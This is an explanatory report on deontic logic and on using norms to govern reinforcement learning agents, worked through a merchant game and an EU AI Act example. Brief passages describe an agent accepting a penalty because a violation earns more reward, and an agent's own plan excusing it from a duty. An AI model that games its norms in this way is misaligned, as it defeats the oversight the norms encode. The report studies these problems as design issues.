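# Constitutive and regulative norms in deontic logic, and their use to govern reinforcement learning agents

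## Norms, rewards and a running example

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and related notions. Philosophers built the first systems to work out which conclusions follow from statements about what ought to be. Computer scientists later became interested in it because it lets them write legal, ethical and social rules in a form that a program can check. Some of them now apply it to reinforcement learning, which trains software agents (such as game players, robots and driving systems) through numerical rewards and punishments. The agent learns to do whatever earns it the most reward. Getting it to follow a set of norms as well is hard because norms have exceptions, conflict with one another, and often include instructions for what to do after someone has broken them.

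### Regulative and constitutive norms

A regulative norm makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted. The doctoral dissertation *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, TU Wien, 2023) uses the duty to thank someone who gives you a present as a first example. Logicians write O(p) for "p is obligatory", F(p) for "p is forbidden" and P(p) for "p is permitted". A prohibition is an obligation to refrain, so "obligation" often covers both. In symbols, F(p) = O(¬p), where ¬ means "not".

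Most norms apply only under some condition. The notation O(α|β) means that α is obligatory when β holds, so the duty to say thanks for a present is written O(thank | present). Once someone has given a present, the unconditional obligation O(thank) follows. Logicians call this step factual detachment.

Permission can be weak or strong. An act is weakly permitted if no obligation to the contrary can be derived. For example, whistling in the street is weakly permitted because nobody has forbidden it. A strong permission is an explicit norm, usually an exception to a wider prohibition.

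A constitutive norm has the form "in context c, x counts as y", written C(x, y | c), and links a concrete fact or act to a more abstract one. For example, driving at 65 km/h counts as speeding on a road with a limit of 50 km/h. Constitutive norms don't oblige anyone to do anything, but many regulative norms would have nothing to apply to without them. Neufeld's dissertation gives the case of a hospital that forbids violating patient privacy. If a clerk opens file X, we can't derive a violation from the prohibition alone. We also need a constitutive norm under which opening file X counts as violating patient privacy. The hospital could forbid opening file X directly, but then a reader of the rules would not see why. The logic of "counts as", which goes back to the philosopher John Searle's 1969 work, has its own problems, which come up later.

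The two kinds of norm, together with a way of settling conflicts, make up a normative system. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, defines it as a triple, which one can write

N = ⟨Const, Reg, >⟩,

where Const is a set of constitutive norms, Reg a set of regulative norms and > a priority relation between norms that conflict. The paper's example comes from the road. Drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right at one if it is safe. A human driver sees at once that the second rule is an exception to the first. A program needs a constitutive norm to that effect, namely that turning right counts as proceeding; otherwise the permission would not be an exception to anything. It also needs some account of safety, for instance that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. So the example already takes four norms, two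 of each kind, plus the priority of the permission over the ban.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, use "normative system" to mean a set of regulative norms alone. In this report, it always means the full triple.

A state violates a single norm O(p|q) if q is true there and p is not. To find violations in a system with constitutive norms, one first derives everything that the facts count as, and then looks for anything obligatory that is not the case. Permissions cannot be violated, so a person who may enter a room but stays outside has broken no rule.

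### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

The standard model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, the actions available to the agent in each state, a probability Pr(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a), which may be negative. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action. This makes it awkward to represent norms that depend on past events, such as a duty to repay a loan before a deadline.

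A state in this model can be just an index in a table, but norms are about things like lights, trees and bandits. A labelling function L connects the two by mapping each state to the set of atomic propositions true in it, such as {at_tree, has_wood}. An MDP with such a function is called a labelled MDP. Many norms concern actions rather than situations, and state labels cannot record actions, so Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, label state-action pairs instead.

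The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, π. The value of a policy from a given state is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows π from there on:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps ahead is worth about 35 now. The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), gives the same expected total if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. An agent that has the Q-function of the best policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

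Q-learning is a way to find that function by trial and error, without any knowledge of the probabilities Pr. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. After each step from s to s′ it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. (Most texts write α for it, but α already stands for the content of an obligation.) Suppose the entry is 20, the agent has just received a reward of 50, the best entry in the new state is 100, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1. The new estimate is 50 + 0.9 × 100 = 140, which is 120 above the old one, so the entry rises by a tenth of that difference, to 32. The agent sometimes acts at random, because otherwise it would never discover good actions whose early estimates were too low.

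Because the agent learns by trial and error, it will break norms during training unless something stops it. Training produces a table of numbers that shows which action the agent prefers but not why. Neufeld's dissertation gives this opacity as one of the main reasons for adding a logic.

### Weighted and ranked objectives

An agent with a task and a set of norms has at least two objectives. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each objective has its own reward function, and the agent learns a separate Q-function for each. Usually no single policy is best for every objective, so the designer has to decide how to combine them.

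The most common method is a weighted sum. Suppose an agent reaches a fork in the road, using invented figures for illustration. One branch yields 150 in trade and one violation, which scores −1 on the norm objective. The other yields 100 and no violation. If the norm objective has weight w, the first branch is worth 150 − w and the second 100, so the agent follows the norm only if w is greater than 50.

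The alternative is a lexicographic order, which ranks the objectives so that no gain on a lower one can offset a loss on a higher one, just as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. In the two-objective version that Neufeld uses, the agent first keeps only the actions that score highest on the norm objective, then picks the one among them that is best for its task. At the fork, it rules out the first branch before comparing the trade figures, and would do so even if that branch's figure were 150,000.

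If a fully compliant policy exists, a large enough weight makes the weighted sum select what the ranking selects. Neufeld takes this result from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. The difficulty is finding such a weight. A weight of 60 works at this fork but fails at the next one if the forbidden branch there is worth 200 and the permitted branch 100.

### Why a norm is neither a reward nor a constraint

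Much of the work on "ethical" reinforcement learning has treated a norm as only a penalty in the reward function. The designer must then decide which acts to punish, and how heavily. This is easy for a single ban, but for the rules at a red light the designer has to go through the combinations of light, direction and nearby traffic one at a time, and nobody could recover the rules from the resulting list of numbers. The agent can also trade a penalty off against other rewards. If a violation incurs a penalty of 50 but earns 60 in other rewards, the agent gets a higher total reward by committing it.

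Treating a norm as a hard constraint avoids the exchange rate. Engineers who work on safe reinforcement learning often write requirements such as "never enter area X" and then block every action that would lead there. Such a requirement describes how the agent will behave, while a norm, as Neufeld and colleagues (2024) stress, describes ideal behaviour, which may not come about. A norm can be broken and still be in force. This matters most when every available action breaks some norm, which Neufeld's dissertation calls normative deadlock. Hard constraints then rule out every action and give no further guidance, but a normative system can still distinguish a course of action with one violation from one with three.

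Norms can also override one another. Speeding is forbidden, but a parent with a dying child in the car ought to speed to the hospital. The speed limit still exists, but a norm of higher priority overrides it. Some norms come into force only when another has been broken. For example, one ought to keep an appointment, and anyone who misses it ought to apologise. The duty to apologise is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a kind of norm that early deontic logics handled badly, as Roderick Chisholm's puzzle showed in 1963.

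The line between norms and constraints is not perfectly sharp. Where the original rules had an obligation of p and a separate permission, a designer can often write the exception into the constraint itself, requiring p "except when q". Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, grant that this is possible but tedious. Amending the rules adds to the work, since each new exception means rewriting the constraints it affects. Contrary-to-duty obligations are harder to build into constraints this way.

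### The travelling merchant

The same 2022 paper introduced a small computer game that has since served as a test case for several methods. Later sections work through the game again, each in its own formalism, so its details are given here.

A merchant crosses a forest to reach a market on the far side. The forest is a grid of cells, some with trees, which yield wood, and some with rocks, which yield ore. The merchant can move in the four compass directions, extract a resource, fight, and unload its goods. In the earlier version of the game, it must also pick up what it has extracted. It may not return directly to the cell it has just left, even when it meets an obstacle. It earns a reward for each resource it gathers and a further reward for what it delivers at the market, and it is penalised for unloading anywhere else.

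Bandits attack the merchant in certain cells. The merchant can end the attack by fighting or by unloading its goods and leaving them to the bandits. It can also try to flee. Fleeing can fail, and the researchers set the chance of failure to 1 for simplicity, so it never works. The labelling function records what kind of cell the merchant is in, what it carries and whether it is under attack. With no norms in place, a trained merchant takes the route with the most resources and fights the bandits who attack it.

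The norms that concern us are the ones Neufeld and colleagues (2024) call "pacifist":

- F(at_danger): the merchant must not be in a dangerous area.
- O(unload | at_danger ∧ attack): if it is in a dangerous area and under attack, it must unload its goods.

The symbol ∧ means "and". The second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, since it can apply only when the merchant has already broken the first. Both norms are designed to conflict with the merchant's interest, because an agent's obedience shows little when it also benefits the agent.

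In the published game at_danger is a label that the merchant simply receives. To give the example a constitutive part that touches both norms, we add one of our own, which is not in any of the papers:

- C(at_bandits, at_danger): a cell where bandits wait counts as danger.

With this addition, the labelling function outputs only at_bandits, and at_danger has to be derived. (The dissertation uses a different constitutive norm here. Its second rule obliges the merchant to negotiate, and unloading under attack counts as negotiating.) The system is a triple with one constitutive norm, two regulative norms and an empty priority relation. It needs no priorities because the two obligations do not conflict, since a merchant that stays out of danger complies with both.

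Suppose now that the merchant stands in a cell with the labels at_bandits and attack. The table shows which norms each response breaks.

| Response | Norms broken, with the constitutive norm | Norms broken, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | F(at_danger) and O(unload \| at_danger ∧ attack) | none |
| Try to flee | F(at_danger) and O(unload \| at_danger ∧ attack) | none |
| Unload | F(at_danger) | none |

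Every possible response violates at least one norm, so this is a deadlock, and unloading is the least bad option. The right-hand column is empty because the labels include nothing about danger.

How the merchant should behave over a whole journey depends on how one reads the second norm. On what Neufeld calls the compensatory reading, unloading makes up for having entered a dangerous area, so the merchant may enter as often as it likes, provided it unloads each time. On the "sub-ideal" reading, entering remains a violation whatever follows, and unloading only keeps matters from getting worse. The merchant should then avoid dangerous areas where it can and unload where it cannot. Most of the experiments use the sub-ideal reading, and the researchers arrange the game to test both requirements. The merchant has no way around one dangerous area, and at another it can choose between a safe route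 and a more profitable one past the bandits.

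## Conditional and contrary-to-duty obligations, 1951 onwards

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published the first workable deontic logic in 1951. In Ernst Mally's 1926 attempt, what a statement described was obligatory exactly when the statement was true. Von Wright based his system on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, and treated obligation as a kind of necessity. The analogy is limited because whatever is necessary is also true, but people often fail to do what they ought to do.

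### Standard deontic logic

Logicians later tidied von Wright's system into standard deontic logic, or SDL. It adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives two axioms and a rule for it:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, so is Op.

The arrow is the material conditional, so p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. It is therefore true whenever p is false, which causes problems discussed below. Axiom D means that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Pp is short for ¬O¬p, so SDL has weak permission but no strong permission.

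K and necessitation together imply that Oq follows from Op whenever p → q is a theorem. This leads to Ross's paradox, in which a duty to post a letter yields a duty to post it or burn it, because posting it makes "post it or burn it" true.

The usual semantics for SDL uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has a non-empty set of worlds that are acceptable by its standards. Op is true at a world if p holds in every world in that set. Axiom D follows, because if p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to hold in some acceptable world. This semantics classes worlds only as acceptable or unacceptable, so it doesn't distinguish a minor lapse from a disaster.

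### Anderson's reduction

In 1958 the American logician Alan Ross Anderson showed how to define O instead of taking it as basic. (Stig Kanger found an equivalent definition independently at about the same time.) Let □ mean "necessarily" and let s mean "there is a liability to sanction". Then

Op = □(¬p → s).

That is, p is obligatory when its failure necessarily brings a sanction. Anderson added the axiom ¬□s, which means that the sanction is avoidable. This makes axiom D provable, because if p and ¬p were both obligatory, s would follow from both ¬p and p, and the sanction would be unavoidable. One can prove all the other theorems of SDL in the same way.

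It is less clear whether the definition explains what an obligation is. The definition is circular if s means "someone has violated a demand". If s means that someone is liable to punishment, the definition implies that every breach of duty makes someone liable to punishment, which is doubtful.

For the travelling merchant, the ban on dangerous areas becomes □(at_danger → s). Once the merchant is among the bandits, s is true whether it fights, flees or unloads, so this norm gives it no reason to prefer one response to another. The definition also implies that whatever is obligatory is possible. If □ covers what the terrain makes unavoidable, the merchant has no duty to avoid a dangerous area it cannot get around, and it breaks no norm by entering. The restraining bolts of 2024, covered in a later section, replace s with a numerical penalty so that violations can add up.

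### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described a man, Jones, whose neighbours need help. Let p stand for "Jones goes to help" and q for "Jones tells them he is coming".

1. Jones ought to go. Op
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. O(p → q)
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. ¬p → O¬q
4. He doesn't go. ¬p

The four sentences describe an ordinary situation. They seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In SDL, however, they lead to a contradiction:

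5. O(p → q) → (Op → Oq), by axiom K
6. Op → Oq, from 2 and 5
7. Oq, from 1 and 6
8. O¬q, from 3 and 4
9. ¬O¬q, from 7 by axiom D, which contradicts 8.

Sentences 2 and 3 have formulas of different forms, although the English conditionals look alike. Rewriting sentence 3 as O(¬p → ¬q) makes the forms uniform and removes the contradiction, but the new formula follows from Op. This is because a material conditional is true whenever its condition is false, which makes p → (¬p → ¬q) a theorem. O(¬p → q) follows from Op in the same way, so the new formula would hold whatever Jones owed his neighbours after staying at home.

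We can instead rewrite sentence 2 as p → Oq. That formula follows from ¬p, again because its condition is false, and so does p → O¬q. If Jones stayed at home, it would follow both that he ought to tell them if he goes and that he ought not to tell them if he goes. If we rewrite both sentences, both become redundant.

Giving up axiom D doesn't help much either, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains. Oq and O¬q still follow, and together they make everything obligatory, including Jones burning down his neighbours' house. From Oq we get O(¬q → r) for any r, and O¬q then yields Or by axiom K.

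Genuine conflicts of duty raise the same problem. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) describes a woman who ought to meet a friend for dinner but also ought to take her child to hospital in an emergency. The child clearly comes first, but SDL cannot express that priority.

In *Handout Lecture 2*, van der Torre, Parent and Sun replace the material conditionals with the necessary conditionals □(p → Oq) and □(¬p → O¬q). The resulting set meets both of Chisholm's conditions, since it is consistent and no member follows from the rest. So the claim that every rewording fails holds only for material conditionals.

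The drawback is what logicians call the pragmatic oddity. Jones stays at home, so O¬q follows, and together with Op it gives O(p ∧ ¬q), meaning he ought to go and not tell them he is coming. The oddity is plainer in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, where someone who breaks a promise ought to keep it and apologise for not keeping it. If the merchant is in danger and under attack, SDL likewise yields O(¬at_danger ∧ unload), a duty to be somewhere safe and dump its goods there.

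### Ranking the worlds

Bengt Hansson proposed a more thorough repair in 1969, following similar work by Sven Danielsson the year before. He replaced the two grades of world with a ranking from better to worse, and made the conditional obligation O(α|β) a basic operator of its own, not one built from O and an arrow. Logics of this kind are called dyadic, because the operator takes two sentences. The truth condition, as Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, states it, is

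O(α|β) is true if and only if α holds in all the best worlds where β holds.

An unconditional obligation Oα is then O(α|⊤), where ⊤ is any sentence that is always true. It concerns the best worlds overall.

David Lewis illustrated the idea with a robbery in *Semantic analyses for dyadic deontic logic* (1974). You ought not to be robbed, so you ought not to be robbed and then helped. But given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped. You aren't robbed in any of the best worlds, but in the best of the worlds where you are robbed, you are also helped.

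Parent's model of the Chisholm case needs four worlds:

| World | Jones goes (p) | He tells them (q) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | yes | best |
| w₂ | yes | no | in between |
| w₃ | no | no | in between |
| w₄ | no | yes | worst |

The best world overall is w₁, where Jones goes, so Op is true. The best world where he goes is also w₁, where he tells them, so O(q|p) is true. The best world where he stays at home is w₃, where he does not tell them, so O(¬q|¬p) is true. If w₃ is the actual world, ¬p is true as well. All four sentences are then true together, and none of them is redundant.

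The merchant's norms fit the same pattern. Worlds where it stays out of danger rank highest, those where it is attacked and unloads rank lower, and those where it is attacked and keeps its goods rank lowest. Under this ranking, O(¬at_danger|⊤) and O(unload | at_danger ∧ attack) are both true. Unloading is also better than fighting, a comparison that Anderson's single s could not express.

The model works only if we give up strengthening of the antecedent, a principle that holds for ordinary conditionals. It would let us infer O(α|β ∧ γ) from O(α|β) for any further condition γ. In the table Oq is true, because Jones tells his neighbours he is coming in the best world. Strengthening would then give O(q|¬p), a duty to tell them he is coming given that he stays at home. But O(¬q|¬p) is also true, so the two duties would clash again. Similarly, the merchant keeps its goods in the best worlds but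 unloads them in the best worlds where bandits attack, so strengthening would oblige it to do both during an attack.

The word "best" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a world is at least as good as every alternative, or only that no alternative is better. The two readings agree as long as any two worlds can be compared. Parent's counterexample has two worlds that cannot be compared, because neither is at least as good as the other. Both are best on the weaker reading, but neither is on the stronger one, which makes every obligation true because there is no best world that violates it. A designer whose norms conflict without any priority between them could run into this problem.

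### Gentle murder and the white fence

James Forrester published a shorter and harder puzzle in 1984. Its premises are that Doe ought not to kill his mother, that if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently, and that he does kill her. In SDL it follows that he ought to kill her gently. But killing her gently entails killing her, so by the rule behind Ross's paradox he ought to kill her, which contradicts the first premise. The puzzle needs only one conditional sentence to produce a contradiction, while Chisholm's needed two.

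In the dyadic logic, O(gentle|kill) is true because the least bad murders are the gentle ones. This implies nothing about the best worlds overall, which contain no murder. O(kill|kill) is also true, since the best worlds where Doe kills are worlds where he kills. This is absurd as an instruction but harmless as long as it stays conditional.

Hatschka and colleagues use a scenario with the same structure, plus an exception. A holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. As an exception, a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it fails in SDL just as Forrester's does, because in SDL a duty to have a white fence entails a duty to have a fence.

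The owner of a white fence inland has broken the main rule against fences, even though the fence is the required colour. Treating the colour requirement as an exception, so that any white fence is allowed, would mean that this owner had done nothing wrong.

In dyadic notation, the two cases differ in what the location alone requires. Inland, O(¬fence|¬sea) is true, so any fence is a violation, and a white one is only the least bad. By the sea, O(¬fence|sea) is false and P(fence|sea) is true, so a fence violates nothing. The conditions also differ, since having a fence is incompatible with obeying the ban on fences, while being by the sea is not. Hatschka and colleagues add that a seaside fence need not be white, so the exception cancels the contrary-to-duty rule as well. This is consistent in a logic without strengthening of the antecedent, where O(white|fence) can be true while O(white|fence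 ∧ sea) is false.

However, the ranking here does not separate how bad a situation is from how exceptional it is. If the general ban is O(¬fence|⊤), none of the best worlds overall has a fence. A fence by the sea is permitted, so some of the best seaside worlds have one. Both can be true only if every seaside world ranks below the best inland ones. A cottage by the sea then counts as worse than the ideal, although it is merely unusual.

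### From a conditional duty to an actual one

To act on a conditional obligation, an agent has to derive from it what it ought to do now. There are two ways to do this. Factual detachment derives Oq from p and O(q|p). For example, if you ought to say thanks when given a present, and you have been given one, then you ought to say thanks. Deontic detachment derives Oq from Op and O(q|p).

Factual and deontic detachment are each plausible alone, but in Jones's case factual detachment gives a duty not to tell his neighbours and deontic detachment gives a duty to tell them. Barry Loewer and Marvin Belzer pointed out in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (1983) that no logic built on SDL can have both and keep Chisholm's sentences consistent. Deontic logicians have mostly accepted one and rejected the other.

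In Hansson's logic, deontic detachment holds and factual detachment fails. Even if Jones sits at home with no intention of going, he still ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming. Defenders of this result say that breaking one duty doesn't release anyone from the duties that depend on it. That fairly describes what Jones owes his neighbours, but it is poor advice to him. The same problem affects a program that controls the merchant, because it needs O(unload) and can't derive it from O(unload | at_danger ∧ attack), even when both conditions are true.

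Many on this side therefore accept a restricted form of factual detachment, in which O(q|p) yields Oq if p is settled, meaning that nobody can now change it. This rule gives the merchant its instruction once it is surrounded. But with O(kill|kill) in the logic, the rule also turns whatever is settled into a duty, so Doe ought to commit the murder once nobody can prevent it.

The other side keeps factual detachment and reads "if p, then it ought to be that q" as a different kind of conditional, usually a counterfactual meaning that q is obligatory in the nearest worlds where p holds. Chisholm's sentences are then consistent and independent, and an actual duty follows whenever the condition is true. Forrester's case is hard for this camp. Suppose Doe is going to kill his mother but could still refrain. By factual detachment, he now has an actual duty to kill her gently, even though that is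 only slightly less terrible and he could equally avoid it. The pragmatic oddity also returns.

Daniel Bonevac proposed in 1998 that conclusions could be withdrawn when better information arrives. Factual detachment then takes precedence, so once we know that Jones is staying at home, the duty to tell the neighbours does not arise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this confuses a violated duty with one overridden by another norm. Defeasible deontic logic, the subject of a later section, also allows conclusions to be withdrawn, but it handles violations separately, using compensation chains.

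Recording when each duty is in force works well for an apology after a broken promise, but it doesn't solve every case of the puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives a four-sentence counterexample, adapted from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. There ought to be no dogs in a neighbourhood. If there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs. If there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs. There are dogs. These sentences cause the same trouble as Chisholm's, even though nobody in the example does anything and nothing happens before anything else.

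Catharine Saint Croix and Richmond Thomason conclude that the paradox has no single solution because it contains several problems, including the way an unconditional "ought" shifts with context. They seem right, at least about the word "ought". "Jones ought to tell them" is true when we discuss how things should have gone and false when we advise Jones knowing that he won't go.

### The Carmo–Jones logic

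José Carmo and Andrew Jones tried to keep both uses of "ought" in one logic, in a series of systems published between 1997 and 2022. Their logic has a conditional operator O(α|β) and two unconditional ones, Oᵢ for ideal obligations and Oₐ for actual ones. It also has two notions of what is settled. Something is fixed in the strong sense, □, if it would hold whatever the people involved decided. It is fixed in the weaker sense, □ₐ, if it holds given what they have in fact decided. The matching possibility operators are ◇ and ◇ₐ. Factual detachment then comes in two restricted versions:

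- O(q|p) ∧ □p ∧ ◇q ∧ ◇¬q → Oᵢq
- O(q|p) ∧ □ₐp ∧ ◇ₐq ∧ ◇ₐ¬q → Oₐq

Suppose Jones has firmly decided to stay at home, although he could still go. Then ¬p is fixed only in the weaker sense. If it is still open whether he tells his neighbours, we get Oₐ¬q, an actual duty not to tell them, and Oᵢ(p ∧ q), since ideally he ought to go and tell them. The two duties have different operators, so they neither contradict each other nor combine to produce the pragmatic oddity. The requirement that ¬q be possible also blocks the absurd duty to do what is already settled.

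The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the logic meets every requirement that Carmo and Jones set for a solution, including independence of the sentences and the same logical form for both conditionals. It then raises two objections. The first is that "ought" doesn't seem to be ambiguous in this way, because the duty to keep a promise and the duty to apologise differ in when they apply, not in kind. The second concerns which obligations are supposed to guide action. Both kinds can hardly do so, because no one can both keep a promise without apologising and apologise. If only the actual obligations guide action, Jones can escape his duty to go simply by deciding not to go, which is too easy because he can still change his mind.

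This second objection matters in practice for an artificial agent. Suppose the merchant's planner has chosen the profitable route past the bandits. If a supervising program treats that plan as settled, the merchant's actual duty is to unload when attacked and its duty to take the safe route is only ideal, so it is excused from the safe route because of its own plan.

A more technical problem came to light in 2026. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, examines the conditions that Carmo and Jones place on the relation "Y is obligatory in context X", where X and Y are sets of worlds. Three of them are enough to cause trouble:

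- 5(b): whether Y is obligatory in X depends only on the part of Y that lies inside X.
- 5(e): if Y is obligatory in X, it stays obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible.
- 5(f): if Y is obligatory in two contexts, it is obligatory in their union.

A student takes an exam graded A, B, C, D or F. Given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. Given that it is C or D, it ought to be C. By 5(b), it ought to be "A or C" in each of these contexts, because adding a grade that the context rules out makes no difference. Combining these contexts by 5(f), it ought to be "A or C" given that it is A, B, C or D. Now suppose the student cannot get an A. "A or C" is still possible, so by 5(e) it remains obligatory given that the grade is B, C or D. By 5(b) again, the grade ought to be C, even though a B is available.

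The problem comes from condition 5(e), which is strengthening of the antecedent, limited to cases where the duty can still be met. This condition fails in Hansson's semantics, so the argument fails at that step. The best outcome among A, B, C and D is an A, so "A or C" is obligatory, but the best among B, C and D is a B, so "A or C" is no longer obligatory.

Using a slightly different selection of the conditions, Kjos-Hanssen proves a worse result that he calls conditional explosion. If a duty has been broken, anything compatible with the breach becomes obligatory. A merchant in a dangerous area would be obliged both to fight and to unload.

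The strongest version of the 1997 system also requires any two obligations in the same context to combine into one. Fighting and unloading would then combine into an impossible duty, which another condition rules out. These conditions can all hold only if there is at most one way of doing wrong. Kjos-Hanssen's classification for finite sets of worlds confirms this. Either nothing is obligatory, or only trivial things are, or there is exactly one forbidden world and the only duty is to avoid it. He checked the proofs in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

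This result is severe for the 1997 system, because the purpose of a contrary-to-duty logic is to distinguish better violations from worse ones. The exam argument also affects the 2022 version, though less drastically. It does not undermine the idea of separating ideal from actual obligations, which could be built on a different conditional.

### A contrary-to-duty rule in the EU AI Act

Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, finds contrary-to-duty obligations in the European Union's main law on AI. High-risk AI systems must conform to the Act's requirements. Under Article 20(1), a provider that has reason to think a system it has put on the market does not conform must "immediately take the necessary corrective actions", which include withdrawing, disabling or recalling it. Write h for "the system is high-risk", c for "it conforms" and r for "the provider takes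 corrective action". Leaving out the provider's beliefs for the moment, the two rules are

O(c|h) and O(r|h ∧ ¬c).

To match Chisholm's pattern, Lawniczak adds that if the system conforms, the provider must not take corrective action. Lawniczak concedes in a footnote that "need not" may be the better reading, and it surely is, since nothing in Article 20(1) forbids a provider from recalling a conforming system. On that reading there is no duty to refrain, so SDL no longer produces a contradiction. The pragmatic oddity remains, because for a high-risk system that does not conform, SDL still gives O(c ∧ r), a duty to have a conforming system and recall it.

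Strictly, the duty in Article 20(1) arises when the provider considers, or has reason to consider, that the system does not conform, whether or not it does. If b stands for that belief or reason, the rule is O(r|h ∧ b). The rule is contrary-to-duty only when the suspicion is correct, because a provider with good grounds for a mistaken suspicion must act although no one has broken the primary duty. A provider with no reason for suspicion has no duty under this provision, even if its system is defective.

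Article 36(4) also differs in that one party breaks the rule and another has to respond. It concerns notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether systems conform. If one of them fails in its obligations, the public authority that approved it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its status. O(α|β) does not specify who has which duty.

Lawniczak encoded several such provisions in the Carmo–Jones logic using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and the automatic provers handled the selected examples correctly. This is encouraging, but the exam argument is a reason for caution, since a logic can pass such tests and still yield a bad conclusion when there are more than two or three outcomes to rank. Applying O(r|h ∧ ¬c) also requires knowing which systems count as high-risk and which acts count as corrective action, and no logic in this section supplies that information.

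## Constitutive norms and how they feed obligations, 1969–2006

Constitutive norms determine which systems count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The American philosopher John Searle gave such norms their usual form, "X counts as Y in context C", in *Speech Acts* (1969). He contrasted table manners, which regulate something people would do anyway, with the rules of chess. Without those rules, people could still move pieces around a board, but they wouldn't be playing chess.

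Searle gives other examples in *Human Social Reality and Language*: a ball kicked into a net counts as a goal, a certain knight move counts as check, and certain sounds from someone's mouth count as a promise. He calls a fact brute if it can exist without any institution, and institutional if it depends on constitutive rules. It is a brute fact that a ball is in a net, and an institutional fact that a team has scored. In *Constitutive Rules*, he stresses that institutional facts bring new powers with them. John Rawls had made a similar point in 1955, that a runner can't steal a base unless the rules of baseball apply.

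### Are constitutive norms dispensable?

One objection is that we could state every constitutive norm as a regulative one. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross, who also devised the paradox about the letter, illustrated this with a story in 1957. Sun and van der Torre's *Combining Constitutive and Regulative Norms in Input/Output Logic* uses it as an example. Anyone who has eaten the chief's food is "tû-tû", and anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a purification ceremony. The word tû-tû seems unnecessary, since we could simply require purification of anyone who eats the chief's food. Ross thought that the law was full of such words. Tax law, for example, defines who counts as a taxable subject and then attaches liabilities to that status.

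A variant of the objection treats constitutive norms as mere definitions. If "property" is short for "fenced field", we can replace "property" with "fenced field" wherever it occurs.

Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre accept much of this. Their 2006 paper, *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, compares two sets of rules about fields. The first forbids people to enter a fenced field. The second forbids them to trespass on property and adds that a fenced field counts as property. The same acts violate both sets.

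If the rules change so that inherited land also becomes property, the second design needs one new constitutive norm, while the first needs a new version of every rule about fenced fields. If there are five ways to acquire property and 20 norms that mention it, we need 25 norms with the concept of property and may need 100 without it. Boella and van der Torre compare this to abstract data types in programming, which let a programmer change how a program stores its data without rewriting the code that uses the data. They also acknowledge that a small set of rules that seldom changes may be simpler without the extra layer.

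This also answers the objection about definitions. A definition gives the whole meaning of a term, but a counts-as rule usually gives only one sufficient condition. Lawmakers can add more conditions and exceptions later, and anyone who had replaced "property" with the current list would then have to redo the replacement.

The reply defends the usefulness of constitutive norms but leaves open Searle's stronger claim that they create new kinds of activity. Usefulness is enough for a program that has to apply norms. Searle wrote that constitutive rules also regulate. Boella and van der Torre explain that these rules regulate indirectly, by determining which regulative norms apply. For example, entering a field is a violation only if the field is property.

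### Logics of "counts as"

In 1996 Andrew Jones, co-developer of the Carmo–Jones logic, and Marek Sergot published an influential logic of constitutive norms in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power*. They write A ⇒ₛ B when A counts as B in institution s, meaning that A is enough for the institution to create B. They wanted to describe powers, such as a priest's power to marry people, which differ from permissions. If a bishop forbids a priest to marry a couple and the priest performs the ceremony anyway, the priest has broken a rule but the couple may still be married.

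Their logic has three main axioms:

- If A counts as B and A counts as C, then A counts as B ∧ C.
- If A counts as B and C counts as B, then A ∨ C counts as B.
- If A counts as B and B counts as C, then A counts as C.

In Jones and Sergot's logic, "counts as" doesn't follow the material conditional's rule that a → b entails a → (b ∨ c), where ∨ means "or". If a priest's words count as marrying a couple, they don't also count as bringing it about that either the couple is married or Nixon is impeached.

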